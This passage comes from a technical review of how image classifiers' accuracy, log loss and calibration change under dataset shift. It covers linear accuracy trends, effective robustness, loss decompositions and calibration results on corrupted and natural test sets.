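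In this model, the slope near 1 for CIFAR-10.1 means that the new pictures are harder on average but vary about as much in difficulty. The slope of about 0.5 for CINIC-10 would mean that its ImageNet pictures vary more in difficulty than CIFAR-10's. That is plausible, since they include both clear photographs of airliners and photographs of cows labelled "deer", but nobody has measured these difficulties independently of the classifiers.

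Recht and colleagues stress that the model is an illustration, not the true explanation. It assumes that one number describes how hard an image is for every classifier, which fails if one network is good at airliners and another at military jets. Mania and Sra assume less. They say the line arises partly because a weaker classifier rarely gets an image right when a stronger one gets it wrong, and they checked their conditions on remade test sets.

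### A model of signal and noise

Miller and colleagues derive a line from the distribution of the images instead. In their model, two equally common classes have labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. An image is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, scattered around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Here $\mu$ is a vector that separates the classes, not a mean difficulty. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ has the probit accuracy

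$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\|\theta\|\,\sigma},$$

which is a ratio of signal to noise. The shift multiplies the signal by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and moves the class centres by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The new accuracy is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{orig}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta^\top\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

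In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed $\theta$, so the last term nearly vanishes. For a 32×32 colour picture, which has 3,072 numbers, the cosine of the angle between the two would typically be about 0.02. All the classifiers then lie close to a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$.

This result requires the direction of the shift to be unrelated to the classifier and the noise to be equally strong in every direction. Either assumption can fail in practice.

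Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C seems to break the second assumption. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so photographs vary much more in broad patches of light and dark than in fine detail. Gaussian noise adds the same variance to both, so it obscures the fine detail first. Two networks can be equally accurate on clean pictures, but the one that relies more on fine detail will do worse on noisy ones.

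The R² for Gaussian noise was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 pictures, the R² rose to 0.93, as the model predicts. But the model does not explain why many corruptions follow a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and the reason is unclear.

### Tissue slides from a new hospital

Camelyon17 is a more worrying exception because the shift is realistic. Its images are small patches from microscope slides of lymph nodes, labelled by whether they contain tumour tissue. The training slides come from three hospitals and the new test slides come from a fourth, which stains and scans its tissue differently. Among classifiers with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. The R² was 0.40.

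Miller and colleagues looked for the cause of this spread. Averaging ten training runs of each network left R² at 0.39, so random variation between runs doesn't explain it. Randomly varying the colours of the training images, to imitate differences in staining, raised R² to 0.77, and combining this with averaging over ten runs raised it to 0.95. However, all these networks had high source accuracy, so it is unclear whether less accurate ones would follow the same trend.

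The new test set's 85,054 patches come from only ten slides. Patches from the same slide look alike, so a network that misclassifies one may misclassify thousands. Miller and colleagues simulated this by building large test sets from altered copies of a few CIFAR-10.2 pictures of airplanes and cats. R² was 0.66 with very few distinct pictures and 0.94 with a hundred or more per class. A poor fit may therefore be partly due to too little variety in the test set.

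### When better on one dataset means worse on the other

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found cases where classifiers with higher accuracy on the source dataset had lower accuracy on the new one. This can happen when a classifier relies on a feature that helps on the source dataset but causes errors on the new one.

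For example, the shape of an animal might identify it correctly 80% of the time in both datasets, while the background does so 95% of the time in the source dataset and 30% in the new one. A classifier that uses the background for a share $p$ of its decisions, and the shape for the rest, would have an accuracy of $80 + 15p$ percent on the source dataset and $80 - 50p$ percent on the new one. For every point it gains on the source dataset by using the background, it loses more than three on the new one.

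Teney and colleagues studied Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their random starting points. They retrained each network's last layer for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer training slightly raised source accuracy but lowered accuracy at the new hospital. This pattern disappeared when they pooled the ten networks and kept only the results after ten passes, because the networks also differed from one another. They argue that earlier studies missed such inverse patterns because they compared too narrow a range of classifiers.

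To widen the range, they also trained groups of 24 classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features, which made the decline much easier to see. They found inverse patterns of varying strength in four of five further datasets, although one of the clearest cases involved text rather than pictures. They also cite a study by Kaplun and colleagues, who found a subset of CIFAR pictures on which more accurate classifiers do worse, so an upward trend across a whole dataset can hide a downward trend in part of it.

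This criticism is weaker for CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, because Miller and colleagues tested networks after every pass through the training data and found that accuracies on the two datasets still followed one upward line. But they didn't search for classifiers with unusual features. Their results cover classifiers that people normally train, and a different kind of classifier with lower source accuracy might do better on the new dataset.

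### Wrong labels and misleading clues

Wrong training labels can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) used a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which colour gave a clue to the label, but a weaker one in the new test set. They trained each network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. Accuracy on the source and new distributions rose together when few labels were wrong, but when many were wrong, classifiers that did better on the source distribution did worse on the new one.

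They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on FMoW satellite images, adding label noise at a rate of 0.5. The region where a picture was taken gave a clue to its label. Accuracy on the two datasets was again inversely related among networks that fitted all the noisy labels. Among networks that did not fit them all, the relationship was positive but weaker than without label noise.

The likely mechanism is memorisation of wrong labels. If a picture of an airport is mislabelled "stadium", a network can fit that label only by using irrelevant details. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers. Under their conditions, the chance that the shift makes a correct answer wrong is at least $1 - e^{-\Gamma}$, where $\Gamma$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of irrelevant features that the classifier uses. More training data may not help, because if the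 share of wrong labels stays the same, there are also more of them to memorise.

ImageNet also has some wrong labels, but classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-V2 still rises roughly linearly with their accuracy on ImageNet. This is consistent with the experiments, which combined much heavier label noise with a misleading clue that the researchers built in. Both seem necessary for the reversal on these datasets.

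### The choice of test datasets

Whether a line appears also depends on which datasets researchers choose. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with collections of the same digits, coloured in different ways. Two collections have the same link between colour and label, at strengths of 90% and 80%, and a third has the opposite link. Standard methods learn to use colour, so they do well on the first two collections and badly on the third. Adding another collection with the usual link leaves the third as an outlier, but adding one with the opposite link brings the worst result much closer to the typical one.

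If the same shortcuts work on every dataset in a benchmark, models that are more accurate on one dataset will tend to be more accurate on the others, and avoiding shortcuts will do little to improve a method's results. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented standard training on several datasets at once matched the best specialised methods across seven benchmarks. This may be because the specialised methods are ineffective, or because the benchmarks don't contain the kind of shift that those methods address.

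CINIC-10 and STL-10 have a similar limitation. Both contain web photographs under ordinary class names, and a blue background probably suggests "airplane" or "bird" in all of these datasets. The lines are therefore good evidence about new datasets like these, but much weaker evidence about a dataset where most airplanes are in hangars.

### Effective robustness

The line provides a baseline for judging claims of robustness. Taori and colleagues give the example of one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is more accurate on the new dataset, but it may have achieved this only through its higher source accuracy. They define effective robustness as

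$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{orig}}(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ is the new accuracy that ordinary classifiers with the same source accuracy would have. A classifier on the line has $\rho = 0$.

A high effective robustness $\rho$ alone doesn't make a classifier useful. The Wide ResNet scores 95.9% on CIFAR-10 and 89.7% on CIFAR-10.1, and replacing half of its answers with random guesses would lower these accuracies to about 53% and 50%. An ordinary classifier with 53% on CIFAR-10 would score only about 35% on CIFAR-10.1, so the altered network has an effective robustness of about 15 points. To catch such cases, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new dataset that a method causes, which here is a loss of 40 points.

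They tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Of the classifiers, 86 used a special method for robustness and 30 were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. The special methods gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had only a weak correlation with robustness to artificial corruptions (0.24) and almost no correlation with robustness to adversarial changes (−0.05).

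Among the more accurate networks, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained the most from extra data, at 2.1 points. The accuracy of the best network trained with Google's 300 million pictures still dropped 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with the 8.6 points the line predicted.

The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes. Classifiers trained on extra data had an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points there.

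### What pretraining changes

Engineers pretrain most networks today on a large dataset, then fine-tune them (train them further) on the source dataset. Pretraining on ImageNet and fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but Miller and colleagues found that the networks stayed on the usual line relating the two accuracies. The same was true for satellite images.

For photographs from wildlife cameras, the accuracies of networks pretrained on ImageNet fell on a different line from those of networks trained from scratch. Miller and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet shows animals from many angles, while each wildlife camera has a fixed view. Satellite images are all taken from directly above, so training on other angles would help less with them.

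A pretrained network can depart further from the line without fine-tuning. ImageNet classifiers applied directly to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 lay above the usual line, with more similar accuracies on the two datasets. They had never trained on CIFAR-10, so they had no advantage on it from training. They were still somewhat less accurate on CIFAR-10.2, which suggests that its images are also a little harder.

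CLIP learned from captioned web pictures and can classify a new picture by comparing it with a written description of each class. The two CLIP models that did well on ObjectNet have about 60% accuracy on ImageNet. They were also well above the line on every other natural ImageNet shift that Miller and colleagues tested, but only slightly above it on CIFAR-10.2. Like the untuned ImageNet classifiers, CLIP was not trained on the source dataset (in CLIP's case, ImageNet), which may explain part of its advantage. Effective robustness tends to shrink during fine-tuning, even as accuracy rises.

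### Robustness or familiar pictures

CLIP's advantage has two possible explanations. A network trained on varied pictures may learn features that work in many settings, or the training data may include so many pictures like those in the new test set that the test set is no longer really new. In the signal-and-noise model, the second explanation means that pretraining has given the classifier information about $\Delta$, the direction of the shift, so the argument for a common line no longer applies.

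Some evidence suggests that classifiers depart from the line when their training data includes images like those in the second dataset. ImageNet's annotators were told to avoid drawings and paintings, but large web collections contain many of them, and extra data helped far more on ImageNet-R, which includes such images, than on ImageNet-V2. Satellite images are rarer on the web, and a classifier built on CLIP's features did not clearly depart from the line on them.

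But familiar pictures can't fully explain effective robustness. Taori and colleagues report 22.7 points of it on ImageNet-R for an adversarially trained network that used no extra pictures. Extra pictures from the same source as the test set do not always help, either. One network trained on CIFAR-10 and unlabelled pictures from Tiny Images, possibly including some from CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, still lay exactly on the line for CIFAR-10.2. However, its makers had selected the unlabelled pictures with a CIFAR-10 classifier, which may have removed much of their variety.

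*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) adds indirect evidence by comparing four CLIP models with the same design but different training collections. Their failure rates on ImageNet-R were close, between 6.3% and 9.5%, which the paper takes as a sign that handling artistic styles depends little on the details of the training data. The models differed more on some other tests. The paper suggests that strict quality filtering may have removed images of partly hidden objects from one collection, leaving the model trained on it worse at recognising objects under severe geometric distortion.

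*From What to How* (2025) examines which cues CLIP uses. Accidental associations misled CLIP less than they misled simple linear classifiers, which fits the idea that it has learned better features. But CLIP did significantly worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and with text in the picture. These weaknesses plausibly come from learning with captions, and a test set of ordinary photographs would seldom reveal them.

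Neither study settles the question. All four CLIP models in the first comparison were probably trained on many paintings, so their similar results on ImageNet-R fit both explanations. A more direct test would train two networks on the same web collection, after removing all images that resemble the new test set for one network and an equal number of random images for the other. Without such a control, a pretrained network's score on a "new" dataset is hard to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) raises the same concern about benchmarks that train on several collections and test on an unseen one, because their usual definition does not specify what data a network may be pretrained on.

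## How the loss changes, and why it can tell a different story from accuracy

The lines between datasets describe only accuracy. Log loss (negative log-likelihood) also depends on confidence, so two classifiers that make the same mistakes on a new dataset can have very different losses.

### Two parts of the loss

Part of the loss comes from stating the wrong probabilities, and correcting them would remove it. The rest remains even after a perfect correction. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, write this split as follows. Let $f(X)$ be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives for image $X$, and let $C$ be the true class frequencies among all images that get that same list. For log loss,

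$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln f_Y(X)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k C_k \ln\frac{C_k}{f_k(X)}\Big]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k C_k \ln C_k\Big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

The Brier score splits in the same way, with a squared distance in place of the logarithmic one:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(f_k(X)-\mathbf{1}[Y=k]\big)^2\Big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \big(f_k(X)-C_k\big)^2\Big]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k C_k(1-C_k)\Big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

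Berta and colleagues prove that the refinement error is the lowest loss achievable by adjusting the classifier's outputs without looking at the images again. The frequencies $C$ depend on the dataset, so both parts of the loss can change on a new dataset even though the classifier stays the same.

Suppose that a two-class classifier always has a confidence of 0.98 and is equally accurate whichever class it predicts. A right answer costs $-\ln 0.98 = 0.020$ and a wrong one costs $-\ln 0.02 = 3.912$. At 95% accuracy the loss is

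$$0.95 \times 0.020 + 0.05 \times 3.912 = 0.215.$$

If the classifier's confidence had matched its accuracy of 0.95, the loss would have been 0.199. The remaining 0.016 of its loss comes from miscalibration. The table shows the same calculation for a new dataset where accuracy falls to 80% and confidence stays at 0.98.

| | Source dataset | New dataset | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 5% | 20% | 4 times |
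| Log loss | 0.215 | 0.799 | 3.7 times |
| – refinement error | 0.199 | 0.500 | 2.5 times |
| – miscalibration | 0.016 | 0.298 | 18 times |
| Brier score | 0.097 | 0.385 | 4.0 times |
| – refinement error | 0.095 | 0.320 | 3.4 times |
| – miscalibration | 0.002 | 0.065 | 36 times |

Miscalibration adds so much more to the Brier score on the new dataset because the score squares the gap between confidence and accuracy, which widens from 3 points to 18. Miscalibration also makes up 37% of the log loss there, compared with 8% on the source dataset. This change isn't visible in the total Brier score or log loss, which both grow about as much as the error rate.

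### Lower loss without higher accuracy

A second classifier makes the same mistakes but always has a confidence of 0.90. Its source loss is also 0.215, because it is underconfident there by about as much as the first classifier is overconfident. On the new dataset its loss is only 0.545, compared with 0.799 for the first classifier. Even if it got just 70% of the new images right instead of 80%, its loss would still be lower, at 0.765.

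Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found an example of this with the MNIST handwritten digits in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* One method they tested, stochastic variational inference, learns a range of plausible values for each network weight instead of just one. It had the worst accuracy on ordinary test digits, but by far the best Brier score when the digits were strongly rotated or moved sideways. It was less confident overall and made fewer confident mistakes. It did not have this advantage on every dataset, and they had trouble getting it to work on ImageNet at all.

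Two classifiers can also differ in loss when both are perfectly calibrated and equally accurate. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients*, considers images whose chance of belonging to class 1 is either 51% or 99%. The best guess is class 1 for both kinds, so a network trained only for accuracy need not distinguish them. If the two kinds are equally common, a network is right 75% of the time whether or not it distinguishes them. A network that doesn't can do no better than predict 75% for every image, which gives a log loss of 0.562. One that does can predict 51% or 99% for each image as appropriate, which gives an average loss of 0.374.

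The difference of 0.188 is refinement error. If the merging happens in the network's internal features, retraining the last layer can't undo it, because the features no longer contain the distinction. Sevetlidis keeps the dataset fixed, so this difference between accuracy and loss can arise without dataset shift.

### Loss and accuracy during training

While a network trains, its loss on held-out images can rise even as its accuracy on them improves. Once it classifies nearly all of its training images correctly, it can still lower its training loss by becoming more confident about them. It also becomes more confident about the held-out images, including those it gets wrong. Meanwhile, it may still get better at telling the classes apart.

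Guo and colleagues noticed that log loss tends to overfit earlier than accuracy. Berta and colleagues tracked the two parts of the loss, calibration error and refinement error, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that they reached their lowest points at different times. The checkpoint (saved copy of the network) with the lowest total loss minimised neither part, and refinement error was lowest at a later checkpoint.

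The invented numbers below show what this can mean for a new dataset. They again assume two classes and a fixed confidence.

| Checkpoint | Confidence | Source accuracy | Source loss | New accuracy | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.93 | 93% | 0.254 | 78% | 0.642 |
| Late | 0.995 | 95% | 0.270 | 80% | 1.064 |
| Late, with confidence lowered | 0.95 | 95% | 0.199 | 80% | 0.640 |

Choosing the checkpoint with the lower source loss would mean using the early one, which is two points less accurate on both datasets. But the late checkpoint, if used unchanged, has a loss on the new dataset two-thirds higher than the early one's. Lowering the late checkpoint's confidence to match its source accuracy removes most of the added loss and keeps the extra accuracy, although the classifier is still overconfident on the new dataset.

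Berta and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling. They tested this with a ResNet-18 and a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers, training each network ten times per dataset. Their method generally gave a lower test loss than choosing by ordinary loss and applying temperature scaling afterwards, and it did so more consistently than choosing by accuracy did.

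Those test images came from the source datasets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rule also works under shift. There is some reason to expect it to help accuracy, because Miller and colleagues found that networks stayed on the accuracy line throughout training. A later checkpoint that is more accurate on CIFAR-10 is probably also more accurate on CINIC-10, even if its loss on CIFAR-10 has gone up.

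### Measured losses on corrupted images

Ovadia and colleagues published losses for networks tested on 80 corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table here gives the quartiles of the losses across those versions. The published labels for the upper and lower quartiles of the CIFAR-10 log loss appear to be swapped, so the table lists them in rising order.

| Dataset | Method | Log loss, lower quartile | Log loss, median | Log loss, upper quartile | Brier score, median | Brier score, upper quartile |
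|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary network | 0.578 | 1.120 | 2.356 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10 | With temperature scaling | 0.473 | 0.871 | 1.685 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ensemble of ten networks | 0.342 | 0.653 | 1.543 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary network | 1.859 | 2.912 | 4.305 | 0.733 | 0.914 |
| ImageNet | With temperature scaling | 1.848 | 2.837 | 4.186 | 0.726 | 0.899 |
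| ImageNet | Ensemble of ten networks | 1.621 | 2.446 | 3.661 | 0.667 | 0.835 |

A classifier that ignores the image and gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 0.1 has a log loss of $\ln 10 = 2.303$ and a Brier score of 0.9. On about a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 versions, the ordinary network did worse than this uniform guess by log loss. It still did clearly better by Brier score, because that score limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

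Temperature scaling lowered the median log loss on CIFAR-10 from 1.120 to 0.871 without changing any predicted classes. It leaves refinement error unchanged, so the reduction comes entirely from lower miscalibration. On ImageNet, the same correction lowered the median by less than 3%. Either the ImageNet network had less miscalibration to remove, or a correction fitted on clean pictures worked less well on corrupted ones. It isn't possible to tell which from the loss alone.

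A better-calibrated classifier can still have a higher loss. On corrupted ImageNet pictures, dropout, which averages predictions made with random parts of the network switched off, had a lower median calibration error than the ordinary network but a slightly higher median log loss, 3.046. Its refinement presumably worsened by more than its calibration improved.

Ensembles did best in the table. They average the probabilities of several networks, and this alone can reduce the loss. If two networks give the labelled class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average loss is 1.204, but the loss of their averaged prediction, 0.5, is 0.693. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) points out that an ensemble's log loss and Brier score are never worse than the average of its members' scores, whereas its accuracy can be lower than their average accuracy.

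Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) found in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* that enlarging an ensemble from one ResNet-50 to 30 improved the log loss on ImageNet-C but worsened the calibration error. On ImageNet-A, which consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, accuracy did not improve with ensemble size. Fewer than 5% of the pictures led any of their models to make a mistake with more than 95% confidence, so most of these mistakes did not add the very large log loss that highly confident mistakes do.

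### Losses on natural photographs

Published losses on remade or related datasets are harder to find. Abe and colleagues compare the Brier scores of single networks with those of ensembles of smaller networks that perform equally well. For one such pair, the score rose from 0.084 on CIFAR-10 to 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, which is 2.5 times as high. For another, it rose from 0.093 on CIFAR-10 to 0.48 on CINIC-10, about five times as high.

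The fivefold increase is close to the growth in the error rate of Das and colleagues' ResNet-18 with standard augmentation, although the networks differ. As in the worked example, when the total Brier score grows about as fast as the error rate, we can infer little from it about how much miscalibration has grown. We would need the score's two parts separately.

On STL-10, how the missing frog class is handled affects loss more than accuracy. Masking "frog" and rescaling the other nine probabilities to sum to 1 lowers the loss on every remaining image, even those the classifier already got right. If the classifier gives an image of a deer 0.5 for "frog" and 0.4 for "deer", masking raises "deer" to 0.8 and cuts the loss from 0.916 to 0.223. Two papers that treat the frog class differently could therefore report quite different losses for the same network on the same images.

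Differences in labelling can make some loss unavoidable. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, prove a lower limit on the combined error of any model on two datasets:

$$D_{\text{source}} + D_{\text{new}} \ge \frac{I(y;t\mid x)}{1-\alpha}$$

Each $D$ is the average logarithmic distance between the true label probabilities and the model's, as in the miscalibration term but for each image separately. Here $t$ is the dataset an image came from, and $\alpha$ is the smaller dataset's share of all the images. $I(y;t\mid x)$ measures how much knowing the dataset helps predict an image's label once the image is known. It is zero if both datasets label the same images the same way.

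In the earlier example, one dataset labels pickups "truck" and the other labels them "automobile". For equal numbers of pickups, the limit is $2\ln 2 = 1.386$, which a classifier reaches by giving each class a probability of 0.5. Training only on the first dataset doesn't push a classifier toward these even probabilities. If it gives "truck" 0.99 and "automobile" 0.01, its loss on a pickup is 0.010 on the first dataset and 4.605 on the second. If 2% of the second dataset's pictures are pickups, they lower the classifier's accuracy there by only two percentage points but add 0.092 to its loss, almost half of the source loss in the worked example.

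### Whether losses follow a line

There is little evidence on whether an image classifier's loss on the source dataset predicts its loss on a new one. Abe et al. extended the accuracy experiments of Taori et al. and Miller et al. to log loss and Brier score, and as far as they knew, they were the first to do so. They found that single networks and ensembles with similar losses on the source dataset also had similar losses on the new dataset.

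For 93 single networks tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, both losses closely followed a straight line, with an R² of 0.984 for log loss and 0.985 for the Brier score, compared with 0.994 for the error rate. On CINIC-10, however, Abe and colleagues describe the trend in log loss as less linear than the trend in accuracy.

The researchers' CIFAR-10 figures don't show how much weaker the linear trend is for log loss than for error rate. The published statistics for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1 are identical, so at least one set is probably a copying error. R² is also higher for log loss (0.894) than for error rate (0.853), which contradicts the description in the text. The lower R² for error rate may be partly because the researchers did not use the probit scale, which straightens the accuracy trend.

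Other studies are too narrow to fill the gap. *Collapsed Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) reports the log loss of CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, but for only two network designs. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) also tests on STL-10, but compares five methods on a single network design. Such comparisons can rank methods, but they can't establish a trend across classifiers as varied as those Miller and colleagues tested.

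Theory also gives a reason to expect a less dependable line. Berta and colleagues analyse a two-class model, much like the earlier model of signal and noise, in which a linear classifier's accuracy is $\Phi(a/2)$, where $a$ is its "expertise level". Its refinement error also depends only on $a$. Its "confidence level" $c$ is the spread of its scores within a class, and the classifier is calibrated when $c = a$. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes $c$ but not $a$.

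Suppose the expertise and confidence levels are both 3.29 on the source dataset, which gives 95% accuracy. If the class centres on the new dataset are half as far apart and the noise is the same, the expertise level halves and accuracy falls to about 79%. The confidence level stays at 3.29, twice what it should be. A classifier with the same expertise but smaller scores would match this one's accuracy on each dataset and have a lower loss on the new one.

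An accuracy line therefore implies a loss line only if confidence also varies regularly across classifiers. That may be roughly true of the ImageNet networks that Abe and colleagues tested, if those networks were trained similarly. It may not hold if only some of the networks use temperature scaling, or if their training times differ greatly.

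## How calibration changes under shift

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on its source dataset and overconfident on a new one even if none of its predictions change. Suppose that it gives every image a confidence of 0.9, and that it is right on 95% of easy images and 75% of hard ones. If the source dataset has 75% easy images and 25% hard ones, accuracy there is

$$0.75 \times 95\% + 0.25 \times 75\% = 90\%,$$

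which matches the confidence exactly. If the new dataset has the opposite mix, accuracy is

$$0.25 \times 95\% + 0.75 \times 75\% = 80\%.$$

The ECE rises from 0 to 0.10, although the classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of image. On a new dataset with only easy images, the same classifier would be underconfident, since it would be right 95% of the time.

### When calibration would carry over

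The classifier in the example is calibrated only on average. Its confidence is too low for easy images and too high for hard ones, and in the source dataset these errors happen to cancel. If its confidence were 0.95 on easy images and 0.75 on hard ones, it would be calibrated on any mix of the two.

The same reasoning applies to covariate shift in general. Let $A$ be 1 if a prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $w(x)$ be the density of image $x$ in the new dataset divided by its density in the source dataset. Among images with confidence $p$, the gap between accuracy and confidence on the new dataset is

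$$P_{\text{new}}(A=1 \mid \hat P = p) - p = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)\,(A-p) \mid \hat P = p\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X) \mid \hat P = p\big]}.$$

In the example, $w$ is 1/3 for easy images and 3 for hard ones. The numerator is $0.75 \times \tfrac13 \times 0.05 - 0.25 \times 3 \times 0.15 = -0.10$ and the denominator is 1, so accuracy is ten percentage points below confidence.

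The gap is zero for every possible $w$ only if the confidence is right for each individual image, not just on average over images with the same confidence. A classifier that had learned the true $p(y \mid x)$ would meet this condition, and *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) notes that such a classifier would be calibrated on both datasets. The condition is hard to meet for ordinary photographs, because if every image clearly belongs to one class, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, and a classifier that matched them would never make a mistake.

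Multicalibration is the weaker requirement that confidences be right on average within each of many overlapping groups of images, such as small objects or indoor scenes. More precisely, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[h(X)(A-p) \mid \hat P = p]$ must be zero for every function $h$ in a chosen collection. If that collection includes $w$, the numerator above is zero and the classifier stays calibrated under the shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) describes earlier proofs of this for sufficiently rich collections, and *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the guarantee to collections that can approximate $w$ well.

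These guarantees do not cover kinds of images that are missing from the source dataset. If it has no polar bears, no weighting of its images can show how confident a classifier should be about polar bears. They also require $p(y \mid x)$ to stay the same, so they do not apply if the new dataset labels pickups differently.

### Calibration on corrupted pictures

Ovadia and colleagues made the first large comparison of calibration under shift. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, and tested each on 16 types of corruption at five levels of severity. As the corruption became more severe, accuracy fell and ECE tended to rise, whatever the method. A classifier that stayed calibrated would have lost confidence at the same rate as it lost accuracy.

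The table gives the quartiles of ECE across the 80 corrupted versions. It adds dropout, last-layer dropout and stochastic variational inference (SVI) to the methods in the earlier table of losses. SVI has no ImageNet result.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
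| Ordinary network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

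On a quarter of the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, the average gap between the ordinary network's confidence and its accuracy, called the expected calibration error (ECE), was about 29 percentage points or more. Temperature scaling, fitted to uncorrupted images, lowered the median ECE across the corrupted versions by about 60% but the upper quartile by less than 40%, so the error on the worst corruptions was still large.

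The ensemble was clearly the best calibrated on the more heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, but not on the mildly corrupted ones. Averaging lowers confidence where the networks disagree, so if corruption makes them disagree more often, the ensemble's confidence falls along with its accuracy.

Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the ensemble did well only because it was larger. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so size alone does not explain the result. Five networks gave most of the benefit. But averaging can lower confidence too far, and Lu and colleagues found that enlarging an ensemble worsened calibration error on ImageNet-C.

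Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on the source dataset does not usually mean better calibration under shift. They based this on comparisons of methods on a few network designs, all tested on artificial corruptions.

### Architecture and size

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues instead compared network designs, evaluating 180 networks from 16 families. Most of the main comparison involves networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, along with CLIP, which they did not fine-tune.

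Two of the families, Vision Transformers (ViT) and MLP-Mixer, divide an image into patches and do not use the sliding filters of convolutional networks such as ResNet. They were among the most accurate and best calibrated families on ImageNet, and their calibration worsened more slowly on ImageNet-C than that of the other families.

Several earlier studies had reported that larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues found only a slight tendency of this kind within most families on ImageNet itself. For example, one large ViT had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while a smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. Under strong corruption, the tendency reversed in most families, and the larger networks were better calibrated. This was clearest after temperature scaling on ImageNet had removed each network's general over- or underconfidence.

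Pretraining on more data made the networks in BiT, a family of large ResNets, more accurate, but it had no consistent effect on their calibration. For the smallest architecture, the ECE on ImageNet after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million pretraining images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million.

Minderer and colleagues found similar results on natural shifts, using ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. If no other network was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given one on ImageNet, none was on the new datasets either. Networks with higher accuracy on a new dataset also tended to have lower ECE there. For some families of networks, a power law $\text{ECE} = a \cdot \text{error}^k$ fitted this relation well.

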